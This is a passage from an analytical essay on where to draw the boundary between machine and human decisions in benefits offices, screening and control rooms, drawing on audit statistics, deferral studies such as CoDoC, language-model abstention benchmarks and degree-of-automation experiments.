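Officials can check some of these files through a random audit. One in 950 of the unflagged claims is fraudulent, so a random sample of 950 contains one fraud on average, but there is a 37% chance that it contains none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, officials have to open about 2,850 claims, which adds 57% to the 5,000 they already review. Rarer problems require a much larger sample. If an unlisted failure affected only ten of the 95,000 unflagged claims, officials would need to open about a quarter of them for the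 same 95% chance.

These figures assume that an auditor recognises every fraud in the sample. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, note that an operator may fail to react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm. An auditor who knows that a claim went unflagged might likewise read it less carefully. DWP mixes randomly chosen advance requests with flagged ones without telling staff which are which, a sensible defence against this problem.

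### What a pause can undo

The argument from reversibility combines two benefits that an office should consider separately. A pause lets someone stop an error before it has any effect. Undoing an error after a refusal letter has gone out depends on appeals and back payments, which a fully automated office could also offer.

A pause also helps with an unknown failure only if something reveals the failure in time. Suppose an office holds each refusal for 14 days. If an official rereads the same file at the end, little has changed. But if the office tells the claimant the proposed reason on the first day, she can reply that the wages belong to someone else with the same name, which is information that neither the machine nor the official had. No practical pause would be long enough to catch flawed guidance that takes years to come to light. Waiting also leaves a claimant who is entitled to money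 without it for another 14 days.

Some processes cannot be paused while a person decides what to do. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes industrial plants and cockpits in which automatic systems ran the normal operation and people took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge points out that a crew has to stabilise an aircraft in flight because nobody can simply switch it off. Plant operators might arrive up to half an hour before taking control, to get a feel for the process. People who have to take over at once act on minimal information, such as the operator of a 2021 drone strike who, according to *Communications of the ACM*, had a doubt but no time to resolve it. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it. The argument from reversibility therefore applies much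 better to benefit claims and loans than to emergencies.

### Failures that the boundary creates

Bainbridge's main objection is that designers automate what they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. Removing the easy parts of the job can make the hard parts harder. Skills fade without use, and the first operators of an automated plant may rely on abilities from their years of manual control, which their successors will never acquire. People also cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, however motivated they are. If an organisation installed the machine because it decides better than people, it is unclear what standard a person should use to judge its decisions.

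Bainbridge adds that no trainer can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. Benefits software that fills gaps in wage records with estimates might hide a failing data feed in the same way. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously, which here would mean leaving the gaps visible.

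The objection applies most strongly to division by case, where officials see only the cases the machine passes to them. Under division by stage, officials decide every claim and so stay in practice, though they may lose the ability to find and compare records themselves.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, object to dividing work by listing what people do better and what machines do better. The best-known list of this kind comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. "Machines retrieve and recognise patterns, people judge" has the same form. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that such lists fail because automation changes how people work. An official who used to read whole files learned in passing what an ordinary claim looks like. Once software marks the discrepancies, the official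 may read only the marked lines and gradually lose the knowledge of context that was the reason for keeping a person involved.

A later medical review supports part of this. In *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026) conclude that assistance redistributes mental work. It can make the visual search easier while adding supervision and coordination, and the clinician has to stay ready to resume control. Dekker and Woods would ask how people and machines can get along instead of who does what. This is useful advice, but someone still has to decide which permissions the software gets. Their argument supports re-examining a boundary after staff have adapted to it more than it supports removing the boundary altogether.

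Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the models designers use to allocate work need large amounts of data on human performance, which mostly do not exist. They also share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex systems are essentially unpredictable.

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that the most dangerous systems combine two properties. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can readily see, and they are tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack or time to intervene. Extra safeguards can add to the danger because they bring new interactions. Perrow also described a conflict over control, since unforeseen interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, whereas tight coupling calls for responses fixed in advance. A controlled boundary is meant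 to allow both. Perrow's argument is a weaker objection to such a boundary in a benefits office than in a nuclear reactor, because one claim can usually wait without disturbing the next. The objection would become stronger if agencies linked their systems so closely that a wrong entry in one stopped payments in another within hours.

The handover between machine and person adds its own ways to fail. Suppose that software processes 2,000 claims a day and passes 5% of them to officials, who can settle 100 a day. Then employers change the format of their wage records, and the software can no longer interpret one claim in five. Officials now receive 400 claims a day, so their queue grows by 300 daily. They can either decide faster or let claimants wait, just when the software is least reliable. Bainbridge observed that a person who takes over in abnormal conditions should be more skilled and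 less busy than usual, but these officials are busier.

Other handover failures are harder to notice. The software may pass on its conclusion but omit the record that contradicted it, or an official may assume that the software has checked a claimant's identity when it has not. Bainbridge compares not knowing which tasks the computer is handling to working in a human team without a clear allocation of responsibility. A wholly manual office would have none of these failures. Theory alone cannot settle whether the boundary prevents more unknown failures than it introduces.

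### Measuring a fall in unknown failures

An office can count unforeseen failures by listing every type of failure its staff know of before a trial begins, then closing the list. The office then assigns comparable claims at random to the old design and the new one, and audits the same share of each. Reviewers who do not know which design handled a claim judge whether any failure they find was on the list. Equal auditing is essential because a design in which officials read more files will also uncover more failures, so an automated office where nobody checks the files could otherwise appear to have the best record.

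If the audit finds no unlisted failures, the office can put an upper bound on their rate with the rule of three, which Li and Zhao apply to new variables. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/*n*. For an audit of 3,000 claims, that bound is about one in 1,000. To lower it to one in 10,000, the office would need to audit about 30,000 claims and find no unlisted failures.

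The rule assumes that cases are independent, that the probability of failure is constant, that auditors recognise every failure, and that future claims resemble the audited ones. These assumptions are all doubtful for unknown failures, which may occur in batches after a change in the law or in claimants' behaviour. An audit that found no failures before such a change is weak evidence that none will occur after it.

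Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish such reliability. They also reject testing two components separately and multiplying their failure rates, because this assumes the failures are independent, and experiments cannot justify that assumption in this range either. Anyone who multiplied a machine's error rate by an official's to claim that a disaster is nearly impossible would face the same difficulty.

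The Good-Turing estimate uses past failures to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of failures. Many types seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen. If an office has recorded 40 failures, and 12 of them are of types seen only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 12/40, or 30%.

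The estimate assumes that incidents are independent draws from a stable mix of types, and that staff report all types equally well. It also depends heavily on how staff classify incidents. If a reviewer decides that four of the 12 belong with types the office has seen several times, the estimate falls to 8/40, or 20%, although nothing in the office has changed. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the next new type could be as minor as a misspelt name or as serious as a wrongful prosecution.

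This percentage can rise even when unknown failures become less frequent. Suppose the 40 incidents came from 100,000 decisions, and under a new boundary another 100,000 decisions produce 20 incidents, eight of them of types seen once. The chance that the next incident is of a new type rises from 30% to 40%, but the expected rate of new-type incidents falls from 12 to eight per 100,000 decisions. The rate is the better measure of the supporters' claim. But the difference between 12 and eight could easily be due to chance, and an office would need several times as many decisions to be confident that the rate had fallen.

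Makers of road vehicles have a formal procedure for the same problem. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot make out a pedestrian against low sun. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, developers improve the system or restrict what it may do. Disabling a function in heavy rain, for instance, is in effect a controlled boundary. Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios through extended road tests, varied simulations and analysis of the system's weaknesses. Once they find one, they can evaluate it and reduce its risk.

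Under the standard, developers must set criteria for acceptable risk, show with evidence that the remaining risk meets them, and keep monitoring vehicles after release. They do not have to prove that no unknown hazards remain. A benefits office could adopt most of this, with random audits in place of road tests. But its feedback would be worse, because crashes usually get reported, while a claimant who accepts a wrongful refusal may leave no sign that anything failed.

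## Tests on recorded data of whether machines hand over the right cases

An office that divides work by case relies on the machine to hand over the cases it should not settle. Researchers can test this without risk to anyone by running the machine on old cases with known outcomes, seeing which ones it would have kept, and counting the errors among them. Some of the best results for controlled boundaries come from such tests, many of them in breast-cancer screening. But the machine usually hands over a case only when its confidence is low, so it keeps the cases it gets wrong with high confidence.

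### Chow's rule

The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose that an error costs 1, a handover costs *c* and a correct answer costs nothing. If the machine's answer has probability *p* of being right, keeping the case costs 1 − *p* on average, so the machine should hand over when

1 − *p* > *c*

With *c* = 0.05, the machine keeps any case on which it is at least 95% confident. At 90% confidence, the expected loss from keeping the case is 0.10, which is more than *c*, so the machine should hand it over. At 99%, the expected loss falls to 0.01, so it should keep the case.

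In practice, though, *p* is unknown, so the rule has to use the confidence the machine reports. Suppose a benefits office's model processes claims from people with a type of work contract that was absent from its training data. It reports 99% confidence on these claims but is right on only 60% of them. The estimated loss of 0.01 is below the 0.05 for a handover, so the machine keeps every claim, but the true expected loss is 0.40, eight times that of a handover. On 1,000 such claims the office makes 400 errors, whereas handing them all over would have meant a loss equivalent to 50 errors.

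Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) says that deep neural networks make them especially hard to estimate. The requirement is a little weaker than it sounds, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with *c* = 0.2, it does not matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Slight overconfidence therefore does limited harm, but the contract workers' claims are far on the wrong side of the threshold.

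An office can account for the stakes by giving wrong refusals more weight. If a wrong refusal counts as 10 instead of 1, the machine should hand over any claim on which its confidence is below 99.5%. Officials would then receive the contract workers' claims, but also every familiar claim on which the model is 99% confident and nearly always right. If the model reported 99.9% confidence in its errors, it would still not hand them over. A fixed rule that only officials may refuse claims takes more staff time, but it doesn't use the confidence score, so an inflated score doesn't affect it.

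### Learned deferral

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every handover, as if officials were equally reliable on every case. Learned deferral instead uses past cases to estimate how often the person and the machine are each right, and hands over a case only if the person is likely to do better. If the machine gets 80% of some type of claim right and officials get 70%, the machine should decide those claims, even if 80% seems low.

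A well-known medical example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. Hospitals often cannot alter the diagnostic models they buy, so CoDoC uses only the model's confidence score. A second, much simpler model learns from past cases, each with a score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis. For every score, it estimates whether the diagnostic model or the clinician is more likely to be right. These estimates can be noisy because a hospital may have few recorded cancers, so CoDoC smooths them before setting the range of scores at which cases go to the clinician.

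The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In Britain two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The recorded readings had caught 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the women without cancer. CoDoC left some cases to the diagnostic model and sent the rest for the usual double reading. The researchers tried two settings. At the first, CoDoC caught 71.0% of cancers and cleared 95.1% of women without cancer, or about 14 more cancers found and 250 more false alarms than double reading. At the second, it caught 68.3% and cleared 96.9%, or about 200 fewer false alarms, and cut the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues count the false-alarm rate at the first setting as no worse than that of double reading because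 they allowed a margin of five percentage points, but a screening service might not accept the extra false alarms.

In tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial systems but did not improve the two most accurate. To find out whether any better rule could have improved those two, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed it to hand over cases in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, the handovers brought almost no improvement. Both systems were markedly more accurate than the radiologists, and their confidence scores did not distinguish the cases on which a radiologist would have done better. An office that assumes its staff will do better on the machine's doubtful cases should probably run this check first.

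Earlier in 2022, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues tested a simpler scheme on German data in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Their software decided the mammograms it was confident about, whether positive or negative, and referred the rest to a radiologist. By itself the software was less accurate than the average radiologist, but the combination caught 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than a single radiologist and cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women. The software correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a human reading. Vara, a company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study. The result is good evidence for dividing the work by case, since a machine that is less accurate than a person overall can still be more accurate on the cases it keeps.

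RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* reports a 2025 follow-up by Dutch researchers, who tested 41,469 recorded examinations and used half of them to set the thresholds. Their model estimated uncertainty separately because, one researcher explained, neural networks tend to be overconfident in their predictions. The AI alone decided the 38% of examinations it rated as certain. This approach detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under standard double reading, and the share of women recalled for more tests hardly changed. Among the examinations it rated as certain, the AI would have missed one cancer found in screening, which the first radiologist had also missed but the second had caught.

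All of these tests combine decisions that people and machines made separately. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* does this for an AI and an emergency physician reading chest X-rays. Counting an X-ray as abnormal if either of them flagged it gives a sensitivity of 90.0%, and requiring both to flag it gives 45.0%. The paper calls these figures statistical simulations because automation bias or wrong suggestions could change what the physician does. Handover would also change which cases people see. The recorded radiologists read a normal mix of mammograms, but under CoDoC or decision referral they would see mainly the doubtful ones, and nobody can tell from old records how well they would read those after months of seeing little else.

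### Changes in the cases and in the people

A handover rule that works on last year's cases may fail on next year's. Dvijotham and colleagues took a diagnostic model trained on British and American mammograms and tested it on women from a new American screening centre, where its accuracy clearly dropped. After the researchers retuned CoDoC on 8,783 labelled examinations from the new population, it still caught 6.9 percentage points more cancers than the American radiologists, or at another setting cleared 3.2 points more of the healthy women, with less than half the human readings. They also report a gain after tuning on only 40 local cases, which is encouraging, but a hospital would have no reason to retune if it hadn't noticed that its patients had changed.

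In a milder and more realistic case from the British data, the diagnostic model gave more false alarms than the radiologists among women over 70. CoDoC never received the women's ages, but it handed over more of this group's cases, which recovered much of the lost accuracy but did not quite match the radiologists. This works when the model's scores for a badly served group fall in the doubtful range. It does not protect the contract workers in the benefits office, because their scores are 99%.

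*Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises results showing that no method can guarantee accuracy when new cases can differ in any way from the training data, unless it assumes something about how the cases change or declines to decide some of them. Later methods may reject a whole batch of new cases. For the benefits office, this suggests handing over claims that look unlike the training data even if the model is confident about them, although officials would then receive many claims that are merely unusual.

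Most learned deferral methods assume that a person's accuracy is fixed, although fatigue and other factors make it vary. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) instead give the deferral model a recent history of the person's results, so that it can send fewer cases to someone whose accuracy is falling. They tested the method on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. A benefits office would find it hard to use this method, because it may take months to learn whether an official's decision was right, and the official's accuracy may have changed by then.

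### Whether language models abstain

A language model can hand over a case by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions nobody could properly answer as asked. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields this training covers. A carefully written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

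*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, lists six reasons why a question may be unanswerable, most of which would arise in a benefits office. The reasons include missing facts, matters of judgement, and answers that have changed since the model was trained, as a benefit rate might. The benchmark mixes unanswerable questions with answerable ones, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. But it classes every question as either answerable or unanswerable, and many real claims are partly answerable.

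*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes unsolvable puzzles by deleting a single example from solvable ones, so each pair differs in only one place. Writing unanswerable questions from scratch is easier, but a model might recognise them by their style. An office needs a similar test of whether its software detects that one document is missing from an otherwise normal file.

Some of the failures may occur because models don't report problems they can detect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models distinguish internally between solvable and unsolvable problems but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If that holds for newer models, designers could use the internal signal to trigger a handover without waiting for the model to decline.

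More recent figures concern a different kind of ignorance, where an answer exists but the model doesn't know it. They come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

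Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate". It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 100, it gives 59 wrong answers and hands over 41 questions. If another answers 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 600, it gives 24 wrong answers and hands over 576. An office with few staff might well prefer the first model despite its much higher rate. If the first model answered 970 questions correctly and its rate stayed at 59%, it would also give fewer wrong answers than the second.

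### Searching for confident errors

Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* points out that nobody asks a person to check when a model is certain. Finding the model's confident errors therefore requires a separate search. Random checks are slow if the errors are rare. By one estimate in *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random web pages to find one page of hate speech that a fairly accurate filter had passed as harmless.

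Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to find pages that two filters would misclassify, one for hate speech and one for adult content. In the early designs, participants preferred easier targets, such as harmless pages that the filter labeled hateful, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the filter was mistaken. The researchers then split the task by type of error and paid up to 50 cents for each verified mistake, with the highest payments for mistakes the filter made with the most confidence. In the hate speech test, 27% of submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that participants found, the filter had classified the page as harmless with 100% confidence.

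Participants chose what to submit, so those percentages measure how productive the search was, not how often the filters failed. The search is valuable because people can draw on ideas that the model's builders never had. A public challenge in 2020, described in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, used the same approach on image classifiers. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives people more help by extracting readable rules that approximate the model's confident predictions and challenging workers with them.

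Lakkaraju and colleagues automated more of the search. Their program takes cases the model classified with high confidence, groups them by similar features and scores, and asks a person for the true answer to one case from each group. It then divides its questions between groups where it has already found errors and groups it has barely examined. On the pictures of cats and dogs, it repeatedly asked about white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and asked little about white cats, which the training data included. It found errors more efficiently than random sampling or picking the cases with the lowest confidence.

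The researchers had removed the white and brown dogs from the training data themselves, so they knew what there was to find. The method also needs recorded features that can describe the errors. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which such a feature could be missing. A model learns that spending little time on course videos predicts success, because it learns from students who already know a lot of mathematics. It then confidently predicts a pass for a student who watches little because he is struggling, so his teachers don't step in, and he fails. If nobody recorded what students knew beforehand, sorting the records can't separate him from the students who watch little because they already know the material.

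The definition of a confident prediction is also a problem. Lakkaraju's team set the threshold at 65%, but a model that is 70% confident should be wrong 30% of the time. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidence scores. A ratio of 1 means that the search found only as many errors as expected. For 100 of the contract workers' claims at 99% confidence, one error is expected and there are 40, so the ratio is 40. Their search looks for images whose label changes after a smaller alteration than the model's confidence would suggest, and it found errors at a higher rate than expected.

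Model assertions are short programs that flag outputs which can't be right, such as a car that vanishes from a single frame of video and reappears in the next, without relying on the model's confidence. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, wrote six of them for tasks that included driving and heart monitoring. They checked 50 flagged outputs for each assertion and found that between 88% and 100% were real errors. In the video task, some of the errors had higher confidence than 94% of the model's detections. A benefits office could similarly flag any claim in which a monthly wage rises tenfold and then falls back. These figures don't measure what share of all errors the assertions catch, and someone has to think of each type of error before writing a rule for it.

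### Accepting the AI or using it for triage

An organisation that has to answer for the results may not want even a good handover rule. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, simulated clinicians looking for cancer with an AI slightly more accurate than they are. One score measured outcomes, with 2 points for a cancer found and −10 for a cancer missed. A second score also counted whether the AI's effect on the result came to light. If the clinician would have caught a missed cancer without the AI, there was an 80% chance that a review would reveal this, which took off another 30 points. If a cancer was found only because of the AI, there was a 1% chance that this would be noticed, which added 5 points.

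When clinicians accepted every AI answer, the outcome score was about 0.04 points per case better than without AI. Under triage, they accepted the AI's answer only when the AI was confident, in about 65% of cases, and judged the rest without its help. The gain rose to 0.078 when the AI and the clinicians tended to disagree, but the organisation's own score was also worst then. With more disagreement, clinicians find more cancers because of the AI, which hardly anyone notices. They also miss more because of it, and reviews usually uncover those misses.

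Lehner and Yeo then stopped the AI from settling any case as free of cancer. The outcome gain was still 0.066, and the organisation also benefited. A benefits office does something similar if it lets software approve claims but not refuse them, since people still decide on refusals, where mistakes do more harm. In cancer screening, the restriction would bring back most of the saved work, because the examinations that the AI could no longer settle are the same kind as the 63% that Leibig and colleagues removed from radiologists' workload. Lehner and Yeo stress that their numbers are illustrative, and a smaller penalty for blame could change which arrangement looks best to the organisation. The gain from triage over blanket acceptance does not depend on that penalty, because it comes from the outcome score.

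### Failures that nobody labelled

Recorded data contain only the failures that someone has labelled. The German mammography data left out cancers that screening had missed, including those diagnosed between screening rounds, so the two radiologists who read each mammogram appeared to miss no cancers as a pair. If the software had confidently cleared a cancer that both of them overlooked, the test could not have counted it. The British and Dutch studies did better because they followed women for longer or included some cancers found between screenings, but they could still count a missed cancer only if it was diagnosed later.

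Benefit claims are harder to label than cancers because a wrong refusal may never come to light if the claimant doesn't appeal. Attenberg and colleagues draw a similar contrast between card fraud, which cardholders eventually report, and a hateful page that passes a filter and that nobody may ever notice. A test that treats past decisions as correct would mark the machine correct for refusing the claimant again and count a handover as wasted effort. If the Department for Work and Pensions had tested software against its own past decisions on carer's allowance, a model that reproduced the flawed guidance would have scored almost perfectly.

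## Experiments on where the machine's role should stop

Experiments can show how people would decide if the machine stopped at an earlier or later stage, which recorded cases cannot show. Most experiments that compare boundaries come from cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, and they mainly concern division by stage. They usually compare a machine that stops after analysing the situation with one that also recommends or carries out an action.

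### Status displays and command displays

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail require different responses, and a pilot may not be able to tell where the ice is. A status display shows the machine's assessment, such as that ice is forming on the tail, while a command display shows what to do, such as which flap setting to use. In a simulator experiment from 2001, 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches in icing conditions, nine with a status display, nine with a command display and nine with no aid. The researchers also varied whether the aid was right, how familiar the pilots were with the type of icing, when the ice appeared and how the pilots used the autopilot.

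Both displays helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. Command displays probably did more harm because a pilot can follow a command without forming a view of the problem. A pilot who is told only that there is tail ice has to decide what to do about it, and may notice that the aircraft isn't handling as if it had any. Stopping the machine at analysis seems to limit the damage from a wrong analysis without preventing it, since wrong status displays also did harm.

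The result for unfamiliar icing is awkward for supporters of the boundary, who rely on people to know things the machine doesn't. The pilots had less of that knowledge to check the display against in unfamiliar conditions.

The researchers concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This rule is cautious, and average performance alone would not always justify it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a command display scores one point more than a status display each time it is right and 12 points less each time it is wrong. The command display then does better on average if it is wrong less than one time in 13. But the average is a poor guide if one of those errors could cause a crash.

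### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of them reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rank orders. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did, and again by how well people performed, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, the formula is

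τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of conditions that appear in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that appear in opposite orders.

Suppose one group does a task by hand, a second has a machine that analyses, and a third has a machine that also recommends. The machines then break down and everyone must carry on alone. If the groups score 80, 75 and 60, more automation goes with a worse score in all three pairs of groups, so tau is −1. If they score 80, 60 and 75, that happens in only two pairs, and tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Tau therefore measures how consistent the pattern is, not how large the losses are. The researchers also treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so a real effect that a small experiment failed to detect counted as no effect.

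They then averaged tau across the experiments:

| Measure | All experiments with data | Experiments that crossed from analysis to choosing an action |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine worked | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation generally went with better performance while the machine worked and worse performance once it stopped. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the farther they fall." With more automation, people also tended to report less workload (−0.24) and to be less aware of what was happening (−0.29), though both results varied a good deal between experiments.

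The −0.90 is the main reason for placing a critical boundary between analysis and the choice of an action, but little evidence supports it. Six experiments crossed that boundary, and only two of them measured performance after a complete breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of the three also worked on the meta-analysis. The average across the other seven experiments with a breakdown was only about −0.17. The two results may well be right, but an independent team would need to repeat them before a designer could rely much on the figure.

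The icing experiment was one of the six, but it did not contribute to the −0.90 because its machine kept running and gave the pilots wrong information. It is therefore separate, and probably better, evidence for the same boundary.

The meta-analysis supports the advice of Parasuraman and his co-authors to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions, for much the same reason. But it contradicts the popular rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because the researchers found no degree below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

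### Whether the trade-off holds for experts

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested the trade-off on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). A computerised procedure system helped each crew test the pressure relief valves, and the researchers compared manual work with three degrees of automation. One valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut off the line with another valve. Later disturbances in the same scenario made the stuck valve matter again.

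More automation did not worsen the crews' handling of the failure or change their workload. Their measured awareness of the situation rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis, which three of them had helped to write. Their main objection is that the procedure system in the nuclear study kept working when a valve failed. A working system that helps people manage faults might well improve their performance, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the help disappears or is wrong. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between routine and failure performance. With only eight crews, it might also have missed a real difference.

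The measure of awareness is also questionable. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But as Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This seems a strong objection to the reported rise in awareness, although it does not show that awareness fell. The operators also reported more trouble staying involved at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues think these reports deserved more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that they could reflect unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation.

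In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, which by their calculation raised the statistical power to 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The added data largely address the objection about small numbers but cannot address the one about what failed.

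Both sides are partly right on that point. The stuck valve kept the procedure system from moving to its next step, so from the crew's point of view the automation had stopped helping. But unlike the pilots' command display, the system never gave a wrong instruction.

In another study of experts, twenty experienced air traffic controllers did better with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft, as long as it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, though the difference could have been due to chance. The icing experiment is the clearest result among the three expert studies in the meta-analysis, and it suggests that professional skill does not by itself protect people from wrong advice. It is still unclear whether experts also cope worse after a breakdown if the machine had been doing more.

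### Signallers and a closed platform

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three arrangements that British rail signallers already use. Six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there, ran the same part of the timetable three times in a simulator. In the manual arrangement, they set every train's route themselves. In the middle one, the system sent trains along fixed paths unless the signaller intervened. In the most automated one, a program called Automatic Route Setting used the timetable to choose routes and resolve conflicts between trains. Halfway through each 30-minute run, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed.

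The simulator scored each run against the timetable. The average was 75% with manual routing, 82% with fixed paths and 85% with Automatic Route Setting. The difference between the last two was small enough to be due to chance, and two of the six signallers did best with fixed paths. Automatic Route Setting had a clearer advantage in consistency. The standard deviation between signallers was 1.9 points, compared with 5.0 for fixed paths and 4.0 for manual routing.

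Workload was lowest with Automatic Route Setting throughout, but it rose most when the platform closed, from 1.8 to 3.7 on a nine-point scale. It rose by just over one point in the other two arrangements. Balfe and colleagues link the larger rise to signallers having to get involved again after a quiet spell. While trains ran normally, signallers had spent much more time leaning back and watching under the highest automation than under manual control.

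This experiment comes closest of those here to division by case. After the closure, Automatic Route Setting continued to route trains in the unaffected area while the signallers dealt with those around the platform. The program cannot be relied on to decide correctly during disruption, but signallers can place a "reminder" on a piece of track to prevent it from setting a route across that piece. They used reminders far more with Automatic Route Setting than in the other arrangements, even though the same platform was closed in all three.

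In effect, the signallers tightened the machine's boundary themselves when conditions changed. A benefits office could give its officials similar control, for example by letting them suspend automatic payments for every claim that depends on one employer's records. Officials would first have to know that something was wrong with those records, and the rail study does not test whether people would notice such a problem, because a researcher told the signallers about the closure. The simulator also gave only one score per run, so the results don't show which arrangement worked best during the disruption. Each run included only 15 minutes of disruption, so some knock-on problems that build up over a real shift may not have appeared.

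### Information and recommendations in trauma care

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested the line between analysis and recommendation in emergency medicine. They recruited 35 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors, from six American health systems. Each listened to reports on 12 simulated patients, based on injured children treated at a hospital, and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The researchers chose borderline cases. The reports lasted a minute and a half on average, and participants had to answer within 30 seconds of each report's end.

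For three patients, participants had no AI support. For another three, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. Each participant was due to receive 12 recommendations, nine right and three wrong, and knew only that the system could occasionally make mistakes. One person had technical problems, which left 816 decisions by 34 participants.

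| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Information only against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
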